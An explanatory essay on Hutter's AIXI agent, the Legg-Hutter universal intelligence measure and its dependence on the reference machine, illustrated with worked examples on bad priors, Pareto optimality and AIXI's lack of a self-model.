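# AIXI, its missing self-model, and the universal intelligence measure

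## What is AIXI, and how does it choose its actions?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns to act in an unknown environment, assuming only that some computer program could generate that environment. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined it in April 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, by combining decision theory, which covers how to act when one knows the probabilities, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which covers how to predict when one does not. Hutter developed the idea at length in his 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, and published a textbook with David Quarel and Elliot Catt in 2024.

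AIXI is an ideal agent that no computer can run, but it serves as a fixed point against which to compare other agents. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report for Google DeepMind, still uses it this way. The report treats universal AI, the theory built around AIXI, as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence, and calls that endpoint theoretically well understood. Hutter co-wrote the report, so this is partly a verdict on his own work. AIXI gets the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed, yet none of the hypotheses it considers describes AIXI's own choices as something that the world computes.

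### Actions, percepts and policies

An agent and an environment interact in cycles. In each cycle, the agent takes an action, and the environment then returns a percept, which consists of an observation (such as a camera image) and a numerical reward. Rewards can be rare. In the chess example from Hutter (2012), *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, the agent might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times.

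The history is the full record of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each percept, given the history and the agent's latest action. Both rules may depend on the entire history. Most work on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, makes a simplifying assumption, such as that the current state of the environment holds everything relevant to what comes next. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) makes no such assumption. The drawback is that a complete history never occurs twice in the agent's life, so the agent cannot simply count how often an action worked in the same situation before.

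The value of a policy in an environment is the expected sum of the rewards remaining in the agent's lifetime, which Hutter writes as m cycles. If the lifetime is infinite, later rewards must count for less and less so that the sum stays finite.

If the environment were known, and there were finitely many actions, percepts and cycles, one could in principle work through every course of events and pick the policy with the highest value. Hutter himself says this part is unremarkable, because knowing the environment makes the problem trivial. AIXI's new contribution is what it uses in place of that knowledge.

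### Programs, complexity and the universal prior

AIXI's hypotheses are programs. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite table of rules and an endless tape on which it reads and writes symbols. Whatever a real computer can calculate, some Turing machine can calculate too. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine when given a description of it as a program. If we fix one universal machine as the reference machine, U, we can write every computable process as a string of bits that U can run.

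The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program with which U produces x. A string of one million ones has low complexity because a very short program prints it, while a string of one million coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The idea grew out of work by Solomonoff in 1964, Andrey Kolmogorov in 1965 and Gregory Chaitin in 1966, which *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) lists as the field's starting points. Changing the reference machine changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on x. No program computes K exactly. One can keep finding shorter programs for x but never be sure that the search is over, because some shorter candidates are still running and may yet produce x.

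Solomonoff turned this into a rule for assigning probabilities before seeing any evidence. The rule, called the universal prior, gives x the probability that the reference machine's output starts with x when its input bits are chosen by fair coin flips. The flips produce a particular ℓ-bit program with probability 2^(−ℓ), so the prior probability of x is the sum of 2^(−ℓ) over all programs whose output starts with x. The universal prior includes every hypothesis that a program can express, but each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so a 10-bit program counts about a million times as much as a 30-bit one.

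The rule works remarkably well for prediction. Suppose that some computable distribution μ generates a sequence of bits, and that an observer who knows nothing about μ predicts each next bit with the universal prior. Solomonoff proved that the expected squared errors in the observer's probabilities, summed over the infinite sequence, total at most about 0.35 · K(μ), up to an additive constant. Because this total is finite, the errors must shrink toward zero. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) states a related bound on the number of mistakes. If a predictor that knows μ makes E mistakes, Solomonoff's makes at most E plus a term of order √E.

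There is one blemish, and it will matter a good deal. Some programs stop producing output. A program may print seven symbols and then loop for ever without printing an eighth. Its weight counts towards the first seven symbols and towards no continuation of them. If one adds up the probabilities of all possible next symbols, the total therefore falls short of the probability of what has already appeared. A probability assignment with such a shortfall is a semimeasure, and the condition it satisfies is

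ν(x) ≥ sum of ν(xa) over all possible next symbols a,

where a proper probability measure would have an equals sign. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the difference between the two sides the semimeasure loss, and give a small example. Let the empty string have probability 1 and every binary string of length n ≥ 1 have probability 2^(−n−1). The strings 0 and 1 then have probability 1/4 each. Half of the probability disappears before the first symbol, and after that none is lost.

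No algorithm can tell which programs will produce output forever and which will stop, so one can't remove all those that stop. One can instead rescale the probabilities at each step so that they sum to 1 again, which is called Solomonoff normalisation. However, the unscaled prior is lower semicomputable, and the rescaled one is not. Lower semicomputable means that a program can approximate the prior from below with estimates that only ever rise towards the true value, though there is no way to tell how close they are. Hutter's agent keeps the unscaled prior, a semimeasure, and some researchers have interpreted the lost probability as the agent's chance of dying.

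### The definition in two steps

AIXI's belief is a version of the universal prior for a world that reacts. Its hypotheses are all the environments ν whose probabilities are lower semicomputable, and each gets a weight of 2^(−K(ν)). Write a₁…aₜ for the actions and e₁…eₜ for the percepts of the first t cycles. The belief is the weighted mixture

ξ(e₁…eₜ || a₁…aₜ) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e₁…eₜ || a₁…aₜ).

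The "XI" in AIXI comes from the Greek letter ξ (xi). The double bar marks the actions as inputs, so the expression on the left is the probability of receiving these percepts if the agent takes these actions. It assigns no probability to the actions themselves, and Leike and Hutter stress that an environment in this sense is not a joint distribution over actions and percepts. A percept can depend on earlier actions but must not depend on later ones.

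Hutter often writes the mixture instead as a sum over deterministic programs q that read actions and print percepts, each weighted by 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length. The two versions agree up to a constant factor. The sum over programs also covers noisy environments, because a noisy environment behaves like a mixture of deterministic ones.

AIXI's definition has no separate learning rule and needs none, because AIXI learns by Bayesian updating on a very large set of hypotheses. After some history, an environment's share of the mixture is its starting weight times the probability it gave to the percepts that arrived, divided by the sum of these products over all environments. Environments that predicted badly lose share, and a deterministic program that predicted something else drops out. If the true environment is a computable measure, the mixture's predictions converge to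 the true probabilities along the agent's actual history. The agent's behaviour may still not converge to the best behaviour, since the agent may never see what the actions it avoided would have led to.

The other half of the definition concerns the choice. In cycle t, AIXI takes the action

aₜ = arg max_aₜ Σ_eₜ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ (rₜ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ || a₁…aₘ),

where rₜ is the reward contained in the percept eₜ, and "arg max" stands for the action at which the expression to its right is largest. The formula is easiest to read from the far end. Imagine that the agent has reached its last cycle, m, with some particular history behind it. For each action it can average the final reward over the possible percepts, with ξ supplying the probabilities, and keep the best action. Now go back one cycle. The agent again averages over percepts, but this time each percept leads to a last cycle for which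 the best action is already settled, so every percept carries a known future value. Going back cycle by cycle in this way brings one to the present. Maximising and averaging have to alternate because the agent will have seen each percept before it must choose the next action. Chess programs do something similar when they look ahead, except that they have an opponent's best reply where AIXI has an average.

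AIXI uses the same ξ for learning and planning, so its definition covers exploration without an extra rule. An action with low immediate reward may produce a percept that separates good hypotheses from bad ones, and AIXI includes the later reward it can get from knowing more when it evaluates that action.

### An example by hand

In this example, an agent lives for two cycles and has two actions, left and right. Each percept consists only of a reward. Three programs on a toy reference machine describe environments.

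| Environment | Program | Length | Prior weight | Left pays | Right pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ν₁ | 0 | 1 bit | 1/2 | 4 | 0 |
| ν₂ | 10 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 4 | 10 |
| ν₃ | 110 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 4 | 0 the first time, 10 the second |

The weights add up to 7/8. Suppose the remaining program, 111, loops forever without printing a percept. It has the remaining 1/8 of the weight but adds nothing to the probability of any reward, so the probabilities sum to less than 1 and the mixture is a semimeasure.

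An agent that maximized only its expected next reward would go left. The expected next reward is 7/8 · 4 = 3.5 for going left and 1/4 · 10 = 2.5 for going right, which gives a reward only if ν₂ is true. AIXI considers the rewards from both cycles.

If AIXI goes left first, it learns nothing from the reward, because all three environments predict a reward of 4. In the second cycle it again compares 3.5 with 2.5 and goes left. The plan is worth 3.5 + 3.5 = 7.

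Suppose the agent goes right first. With probability 1/4 the reward is 10. Only ν₂ predicted that, so the agent goes right again and ends with 20, and this branch contributes 1/4 · 20 = 5. With probability 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8 the reward is 0, which rules out ν₂. The agent then updates the share of ν₁ to (1/2) ÷ (5/8) = 4/5 and the share of ν₃ to (1/8) ÷ (5/8) = 1/5. Going right again would now give 10 with probability 1/5, an expected reward of 2, while going left gives 4 for certain. The agent goes left, and this branch contributes 5/8 · 4 = 2.5. The plan is worth 5 + 2.5 = 7.5.

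So AIXI goes right, even though going left has the higher expected next reward, because the information it gains is worth more than the reward it gives up. This choice is best on average under the prior, but it may not be best in the true environment. If ν₁ is true, AIXI collects 4, whereas two moves to the left would have earned 8. If ν₃ is true, it also collects 4, because it stops going right one move too early.

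The numbers also depend on the program lengths. Another reference machine might swap the lengths of ν₂ and ν₃. The value of the plan that starts with right would then fall to 5.5 while the plan that starts with left stayed at 7, so AIXI would go left. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions this dependence on the reference machine in a footnote. With programs of realistic length and long histories, the effect of such a swap often fades as evidence comes in, but two cycles are too few for that to happen here.

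### Why nobody can run it, and what AIXItl does instead

No program can compute AIXI's choices, because comparing two actions exactly would require knowing which programs in its mixture will produce another percept and which never will.

Researchers took some time to establish how far AIXI is from being computable. In 2012, Hutter still described its actions as limit computable, meaning that a program could output a guess, keep revising it, and eventually settle on the right action, although no observer could tell when it had settled. Leike and Hutter found two obstacles. First, if two actions have exactly the same value, improving estimates may keep changing which one is ahead forever. The second obstacle is more serious and affects an agent with an infinite future. The definition of value in Hutter's 2005 book counts only the futures in which the interaction never stops, and for at least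 one choice of reference machine, no procedure of guessing and revising reaches that agent's choices, even approximately. Leike and Hutter also showed that the agent becomes limit computable if rewards count even when the interaction stops later, and if the agent may choose any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best. They regard limit computability as the minimum requirement for an ideal meant to guide practical work, which seems right, because an engineer would have nothing to imitate if no procedure even approached the ideal.

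Limit computability is much weaker than computability, but Hutter had already designed a version of AIXI that a real machine could run in principle. This version, AIXItl, is limited to programs of at most l bits that take at most t computing steps per cycle. The programs are competing policies, not environments, and each must output an action and an estimate of its expected future reward.

A program could win by overstating its expected reward, so Hutter adds a check. Before the first cycle, AIXItl searches all strings of length l_P for valid proofs that a program never overestimates its own expected reward under ξ. It keeps the programs that have such proofs, except those longer than l bits. In every cycle, it runs each remaining program for t steps, assigns an estimate of zero to any that don't finish, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

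Running up to 2^l programs takes about t · 2^l steps per cycle. For programs of 100 bits, the factor 2^l is already about 10^30. The search for proofs takes additional time on the order of l_P² · 2^(l_P), which Hutter expects to be much larger because a proof about a program is normally far longer than the program. It can be proved that AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the length and time limits whose honesty has a proof of length l_P or less, when programs are ranked by their estimates of their own future reward. AIXItl does not use programs that lack such a proof, even if they act well.

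Hutter first tried the more obvious restriction, a mixture over environments with bounded length and running time. He dropped it because the agent would still have to search through every sequence of actions and percepts up to its horizon. In chess, he notes, such an agent would be sure to beat only very poor players, those that search by brute force within the time limit.

Practical agents based on AIXI give up its universality. The best known in 2012, MC-AIXI-CTW, combined a data compression method with a search that sampled possible futures. Hutter reports that it learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules.

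### Outside the world or inside it

Hutter's 2003 account depicts the agent and its environment as two Turing machines. One tape carries actions from the agent to the environment, and another carries percepts back. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot access. Whatever the agent uses to calculate its choices is on its work tape, so no event in the environment can directly change it.

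*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares this arrangement to a person playing a video game. The player, Alexei, sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He is clever enough to hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Demski and Garrabrant take AIXI as the formal model of an agent like Alexei. They call such an agent dualistic, meaning that the agent stands outside its environment and exchanges only actions and percepts with it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) accepts this description and calls AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind and body. In Wyeth and Hutter's account, AIXI's actions respond to what it perceives, but it treats its policy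 as something that no event in the environment can overwrite.

The counterpart to Alexei is Emmy, who lives in the world that she is trying to change. She is an embedded agent, an agent that is a part of the environment it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant give four marks of such agents:

- they have no well-defined channels for input and output;
- they are smaller than their environment;
- they can reason about themselves and improve themselves;
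- they consist of parts similar to those of the environment.

These characteristics are related. For example, an environment much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, making it unclear which outputs are the agent's own.

AIXI lacks all four, and it is larger than its world in a precise sense. It considers every lower semicomputable environment, but, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out, AIXI itself is not lower semicomputable. An environment containing a second AIXI could therefore fall outside the first one's hypotheses, and the guarantees that require the true environment to be among the hypotheses (realizability) would no longer apply. This causes no problems as long as the agent and environment are separate. But a physical computer running an approximation of AIXI would be part of its environment, like Emmy, while calculating as if it were outside it,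 like Alexei.

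## What does the universal intelligence measure measure?

The universal intelligence measure, Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), scores every policy by summing its expected reward across all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compared definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers, and concluded that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They built the formula from this sentence, and each part of the sentence corresponds to a part of the formula.

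### From a sentence to a formula

Legg and Hutter represent the agent as a policy, π. They don't restrict what produces the policy. It could be a program, an incomputable function or a person pressing keys.

The reward defines the agent's goal. A tester can't explain a task to an arbitrary machine, because the machine may not understand language. Legg and Hutter therefore do what animal trainers do and reward the behaviour they want. Since the reward is part of the percept, anyone who specifies an environment also specifies what counts as success in it.

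The measure represents the "ability to achieve" goals as V(π, μ), the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ. The usual way to keep this total finite is to multiply a reward i cycles ahead by γ^i for some γ below 1. Legg and Hutter reject this because γ sets a planning horizon, about 20 cycles for γ = 0.95, and for any horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. They instead admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. V then lies between 0 and 1, and whether early or late success is rewarded more depends on the environment. They argue that this limit doesn't have to apply to the physical universe, because reward is an interpretation of the state of the world. In their view, the limit belongs to a separate goal system, which they include in the environment for convenience.

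In the measure, the "wide range of environments" is E, the set of all computable environments with bounded total reward. These environments can be random, as long as their probabilities are computable.

The measure must still combine infinitely many results into one score. Equal weights are impossible for an infinite list, and they would be useless anyway. Wolpert and Macready's "No Free Lunch" theorem shows, roughly, that all methods do equally well on average if every problem has the same weight. Some critics concluded that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply because their weights are unequal. They are right, but the ranking of agents therefore depends heavily on the weights.

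They take the weights from Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. An intelligence test that shows 2, 4, 6, 8 expects the answer 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces the first four numbers, and it continues with 58, but no examiner would accept that answer. To turn this preference into numbers, Legg and Hutter use the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, K(μ), and halve the weight for every additional bit:

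Υ(π) = Σ_{μ ∈ E} 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

A complex environment can be easy. If it gives full reward whatever the agent does, for example, every policy is optimal. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because they want to reward agents for forming simple hypotheses about the world, and those hypotheses concern the whole environment.

Intelligence doesn't guarantee success in a particular environment either. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. The player gets a note by saying yes, so by the thirteenth note a sensible player has learned to say yes. But the player doesn't know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A dim player who has missed the pattern may say no and live. Legg and Hutter still regard yes as the intelligent answer. Because good reasoning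 fails in some environments, their measure averages performance across many.

### How the score orders agents

Legg and Hutter then check whether the formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low because it exploits no regularity, though it still collects reward in environments that give reward regardless of its actions. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores low. It excels in the chess environment, which has a small weight because the rules of chess take a fairly long program to describe, but it is useless in nearly all the others.

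A very basic learner beats both. It keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation. 90% of the time it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. But it misses patterns that extend over time. In one test environment, the agent earns a reward only when its action differs from its previous one. The basic learner can't pick this up, but a learner whose table covers the last two cycles can. The learner with the longer memory still does badly on a playground slide, where resting at the bottom earns a small reward in each cycle, while climbing earns nothing but leads to a ride down that earns sixteen times as much. To prefer climbing, an agent has to add up its next two expected rewards. Each improved learner can adapt to everything its predecessor could, so it generally scores higher.

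Legg and Hutter argue for this ranking informally, without calculating any scores. They concede that it is usually hard to establish which of two more complex agents ranks higher. They also don't know where humans would rank, and suggest that people, whose brains are specialised for human senses, may not score so high compared with some learning algorithms.

The formula also leaves out how much computation the agent needs to choose its actions. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes as intelligent by looking up every answer in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter accept that such a machine could have a very high Υ, and say they don't care, as long as it succeeds across a huge range of environments. They argue that if a rat could learn as well as a human, its smaller brain wouldn't lead us to call it more intelligent. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), which is about how much computation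 goals require, lists this omission as a difference from its own approach. Other researchers have proposed measures that place the agent inside the environment, so that its computation is part of what happens there.

AIXI gets the highest universal intelligence score by construction. Averaging V(π, μ) over environments with weights 2^(−K(μ)) gives the reward that π can expect in a mixture of those environments, and AIXI is defined as the policy that maximises expected reward in such a mixture. Hutter had earlier used AIXI's equations to define an ordering of agents, and Legg and Hutter derived Υ from that ordering. The match is exact only if the agent and the measure use the same class of environments and the same weights, and AIXI's usual mixture covers all lower semicomputable environments, a somewhat larger class than E. Under that condition, Genewein and colleagues are right that AIXI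 maximises the score by definition. The top score is therefore not independent evidence that AIXI acts well, and whether it implies rational action is a separate question.

### A generalist, a specialist and a change of machine

Suppose only three environments matter. On one reference machine, their shortest programs are 2, 3 and 5 bits long, so their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A generalist earns 0.6 in each environment. A specialist earns 0.1 in the first two and a perfect 1 in the third. On a second reference machine, the shortest program for the first environment is 5 bits long and the shortest for the third is 2 bits long.

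| | First environment | Second environment | Third environment | Score, first machine | Score, second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the first machine | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/32 | | |
| Weight on the second machine | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/4 | | |
| Generalist's reward | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.244 | 0.244 |
| Specialist's reward | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.069 | 0.266 |

The generalist wins easily on the first machine because the specialist's perfect result adds only 1/32 to its score, and its poor results in the simpler environments add little more. On the second machine, the same perfect result adds 1/4, and the specialist wins even though neither agent has changed its behaviour.

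Changing the machine can alter K by at most a constant, the length of the program with which one machine imitates the other. In the example, no program length changes by more than 3 bits, but because the weights are powers of two, a 3-bit change alters a weight by a factor of eight. If the constant is 100 bits, which would be short for a program that imitates a computer, a weight could change by a factor of 2^100.

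Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine can change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the choice was limited to simple machines. In the same list of the measure's merits, they wrote that universal intelligence does not depend on subjective criteria.

### Bad priors

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much depends on the choice of universal prior by constructing priors that make AIXI behave as badly as one likes. Its main example, the dogmatic prior, starts from any computable policy π, such as always doing nothing.

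They define an environment ν that behaves exactly like the universal mixture ξ for as long as the agent acts as π would. At the agent's first departure from π, the reward drops to zero and stays there forever, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell. Because π is computable and ξ is lower semicomputable, ν is lower semicomputable too, and so it is one of AIXI's ordinary hypotheses. They then form a new mixture,

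ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. Every environment in ξ keeps some weight in ξ′, so ξ′ meets the definition of a universal mixture just as ξ does.

Take ε = 0.01, and scale rewards so that the value of a policy lies between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent that maximises expected reward under ξ′ has followed π up to now. ν and ξ gave the same probability to everything it has seen, so ν still has a weight of 1/(1 + ε), or about 99%. If the agent now departs from π, it expects no reward from ν and at most 1 from ξ, which has the remaining 1% of the weight, so the expected value of departing is less than 0.01. The expected value of staying is the value of π under ξ. As long as that is more than 0.01, the agent stays with π and never finds out that there was no hell. Leike and Hutter apply this to a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. If π gets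 every third bit right, AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior does the same, which is worse than guessing at random.

Their second construction, the indifference prior, is for an agent with a finite lifetime of m cycles and two possible actions, 0 and 1. Its reference machine treats the first m bits of each program as a mask and flips the agent's action wherever the mask has a 1. All masks are equally likely, so the rest of the program receives a random sequence of actions whatever the agent does. Every policy then has the same expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

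Υ depends so heavily on the choice of universal machine that Leike and Hutter call it "entirely subjective". AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score within ε of the minimum when Υ uses a different machine. AIXI can also score badly if its prior stays the same and the measure changes. If the measure gives weight 1 − ε to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward, AIXI scores at most ε, and every policy that starts with another action scores at least 1 − ε. For any computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is also a universal mixture under which it scores within ε of the maximum.

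These priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call the machines behind them unnatural, but it is hard to say what would make a machine natural. One proposal is to require that the new machine and a trusted one can each imitate the other with a short program. This excludes the indifference prior for long lifetimes, because the imitation takes m bits. It is much less effective against the dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 bits to imitate the original. For the original to imitate the dogmatic machine, the program must include a description of the original machine, but the rest of its length grows only with the complexity of ε and π, and "do nothing" is a very simple policy. The proposal also requires that one has already picked the trusted machine.

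Other attempts have not settled the matter. Markus Müller imagined universal machines that simulate one another at random, with shorter translation programs more likely, and looked for a stable distribution over machines, but none exists. *From Grind to Grasp* reports that Peter Sunehag and Hutter started from one machine and studied how to build better ones, on which programs of high utility are short. That gives a reason for the choice, but the reason depends on what one finds useful. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) concludes more modestly from Leike and Hutter's result that if some class of machines is especially suitable for induction, it can't be a class that allows arbitrary weights.

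### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, whichever universal prior it uses. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so Pareto optimality doesn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that does nothing.

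The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that some rival policy does at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history that both can reach. We can then build an environment that produces the percepts of that history and gives full reward forever if the next action is π's, and no reward otherwise. In this environment π beats the rival, which contradicts the assumption. Leike and Hutter call it a "buddy environment". It is computable even if π is not, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action.

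"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" concludes that every remaining optimality result for AIXI is either trivial or subjective. Some narrower results survive. Solomonoff's prediction bounds hold on every universal machine, up to a constant, and AIXI still learns the true value of its own policy while following it. An agent that cares only about the next reward succeeds at sequence prediction even with a dogmatic prior, because it ignores future punishment. There are also positive results for some restricted classes of environments, such as ergodic Markov decision processes, where the current state holds everything relevant and no mistake is permanent. In these environments, an agent that maximises expected reward over an ever longer horizon approaches optimal behaviour.

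One can also change the agent. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp adds exploration, and on average over time its value approaches the best available, whichever machine one uses. But it has to try actions that it predicts will very likely reduce its reward or be dangerous. The standard is also strange, since an agent can meet it by falling into an inescapable trap and then behaving optimally there. Leike and Hutter still allow that AIXI may serve as a gold standard for AI, but only as a theory that depends on the choice of machine.

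### Putting the score to a test

Whether a fairly natural machine gives reasonable scores is partly an empirical question. Legg and Veness had already tried to answer it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), using the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ).

They avoided calculating K by generating environment programs from random bits, as in Solomonoff's prior. The sampling already applies the weighting, so the score is a plain average of the rewards earned. For the reference machine, they adapted BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and added an instruction that writes a random symbol. They gave each program 1,000 computing steps per cycle and discarded those that took longer or that never read an action or wrote an output. Rewards ranged from −100 to +100, and a random bit determined whether their sign was reversed, so an agent acting at random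 scores zero.

The simplest agent besides the random one, Freq, tracked the average reward of each action and ignored its observations. Three agents used versions of Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of expected future rewards for each observation and action. The sixth was MC-AIXI, the practical approximation to AIXI. In episodes of 100,000 cycles, the order from lowest score to highest was Random, Freq, the three Q-learners from simplest to most refined, and MC-AIXI, as Legg and Veness expected. In shorter episodes the other agents kept their order, but MC-AIXI did worse relative to them, apparently because its more complex model takes longer to learn. More search per action consistently raised MC-AIXI's score. Letting its model use more of the history helped only up to a depth of about 8.

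Legg and Veness also changed the number of symbols on the tape, the size of the observations and the order of the outputs, and the results stayed qualitatively the same. This is mild evidence that the measure behaves well on simple machines. But all of these variants are closely related to BF, and Legg and Veness acknowledge that they provided only one data point. They also judged success by their own expectation of which agents were more intelligent.

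*Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018) reports an attempt to replicate the AIQ test's results, which matched for Freq and the Q-learners but not for MC-AIXI. The mismatch is awkward because MC-AIXI was the agent closest to the theory. In *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems* (2018), Vadinský judged AIQ the most suitable candidate for a practical test, despite several known limitations. Υ itself is now used mostly as a theoretical reference. For example, *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) starts from the formula, calls it practically uncomputable and replaces it with a finite list of weighted tasks.

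*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) revises the C-test, using a language model as the reference machine and prompts as the programs. The original C-test, which Hernández-Orallo published with Neus Minaya-Collado in 1998, used letter sequences generated by short programs and was a forerunner of Υ for agents that only predict. In the new version, a prompt counts for more bits the less probable its wording is under the model, and the logarithm of the number of tokens the model processes is added to account for running time. Among twelve language models, success fell as the estimated difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.79. This choice of machine is principled because the model contains human culture, but Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that didn't depend on any culture.

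### Why should simple environments count for more?

Even if everyone agreed on a machine, they could still disagree about whether simplicity is the right basis for the weights. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome the link between intelligence and good decisions but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They find the word "simplicity" vague and know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They point out that simple and complex things coexist throughout nature, as when particles form galaxies and molecules form mammals. On their reading, Υ is an ordinary Bayesian expected value with one particular prior, which decision theory doesn't require anyone to accept.

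A defender can partly answer the charge of vagueness. Kolmogorov complexity is exact once the machine is fixed, but the choice of machine is arbitrary, as Leike and Hutter showed. Dominitz and Manski also criticise scientists who use the razor to pick a single hypothesis and discard the rest. That criticism doesn't apply to AIXI, which keeps every hypothesis that fits its history.

The defender can add that some decline in the weights is unavoidable. If the weights sum to at most 1, no more than a hundred environments can have a weight of 1/100 or above, and the same reasoning works for any other threshold. Only finitely many programs are shorter than a given length, so beyond some level of complexity every environment must have a very small weight. This argument is sound, but it doesn't prevent anyone from giving a particular complex environment more weight than a simple one, as the dogmatic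 prior does.

Dominitz and Manski mention two ways of choosing without a prior. Maximin judges an action by its worst outcome, and minimax regret judges it by how far it can fall short of the best available action. Over all computable environments, each rule gives every policy the same score. Some environment gives no reward whatever the agent does, so every policy has a worst case of zero. For every policy, there are environments that give the full reward only for a long sequence of actions the policy is very unlikely to produce, so every policy can fall short by almost 1. Dominitz and Manski could reply that this shows the class of environments is too large. For them, intelligence consists largely of specifying a realistic set of possibilities, and Legg and Hutter's formula fixes that set before the agent does anything.

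The best defence of the simplicity weighting is that Solomonoff's bound holds for every computable process, even though the predictor makes more errors on a complex one before it catches up. Dominitz and Manski themselves cite a similar justification from learning theory, by Tom Sterkenburg, which doesn't assume that the truth is simple. This is a good answer for prediction, because the data don't depend on the predictions and will correct a poor prior in time. But an agent's data depend on what it does, and under a dogmatic prior it never takes the action that would show the prior to be wrong.

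## In what sense does AIXI ignore evidence of its own existence?

Two features of AIXI's definition prevent it from knowing that a machine in the world computes its choices. The first is the interface, since AIXI judges its hypotheses only by how well they predict percepts, not its own actions. The second is computability, since AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so its hypotheses don't include a world that contains AIXI. Critics often conflate the two, but each can cause problems without the other, and they need different fixes.

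### The missing factor

Consider first an ordinary Bayesian predictor that watches both the actions and the percepts and has hypotheses about the whole history. Such a hypothesis, ρ, gives the history the probability

ρ(a₁e₁a₂e₂…) = ρ(a₁) · ρ(e₁ | a₁) · ρ(a₂ | a₁e₁) · ρ(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · …

The factors alternate between probabilities of actions and probabilities of percepts. The predictor multiplies each hypothesis's starting weight by the product of these factors, so a hypothesis gains weight by predicting either actions or percepts well.

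An AIXI hypothesis, ν, has only the percept factors. Its weight after t cycles is proportional to

2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e₁ | a₁) · ν(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · … · ν(eₜ | a₁e₁…aₜ).

No environment can gain weight by predicting the actions, because it only takes them as inputs.

Wyeth and Hutter relate the two kinds of hypothesis by a map that takes a probability distribution over whole histories and keeps only its percept factors, which leaves an environment. Converting an environment back into a distribution over histories requires adding probabilities for the actions, and any will do, such as equal probabilities for every action. Two theories that agree about the percepts therefore map to the same environment, even if they disagree completely about where the actions come from. AIXI has a single hypothesis where the ordinary predictor has two, so it can't weigh one theory against the other.

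### Twenty choices and a chip

Suppose an agent controls a robot, and a scanner is pointed at a chip inside the robot. Before each choice between left and right, the scanner shows whether the chip is in state 0 or 1. Over 20 choices, the agent goes left every time the scanner showed 0 and right every time it showed 1.

Two theories could explain the agent's actions. In the first, the chip decides, so the next action always matches the chip's state. In the second, the choices are coin flips, so each action has probability 1/2 whatever the chip's state. Both theories give the same probabilities to the scanner's readings and to everything else the agent perceives.

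The ordinary predictor soon gives the chip theory much more weight than the coin theory. The chip theory assigned the 20 actions a probability of 1, and the coin theory assigned them (1/2)^20, so the evidence favours the chip theory by a factor of 2^20, about a million to one. That offsets 20 extra bits of program length. If the chip theory takes 12 more bits to write down than the coin theory, it still ends up with 2^8 = 256 times the weight.

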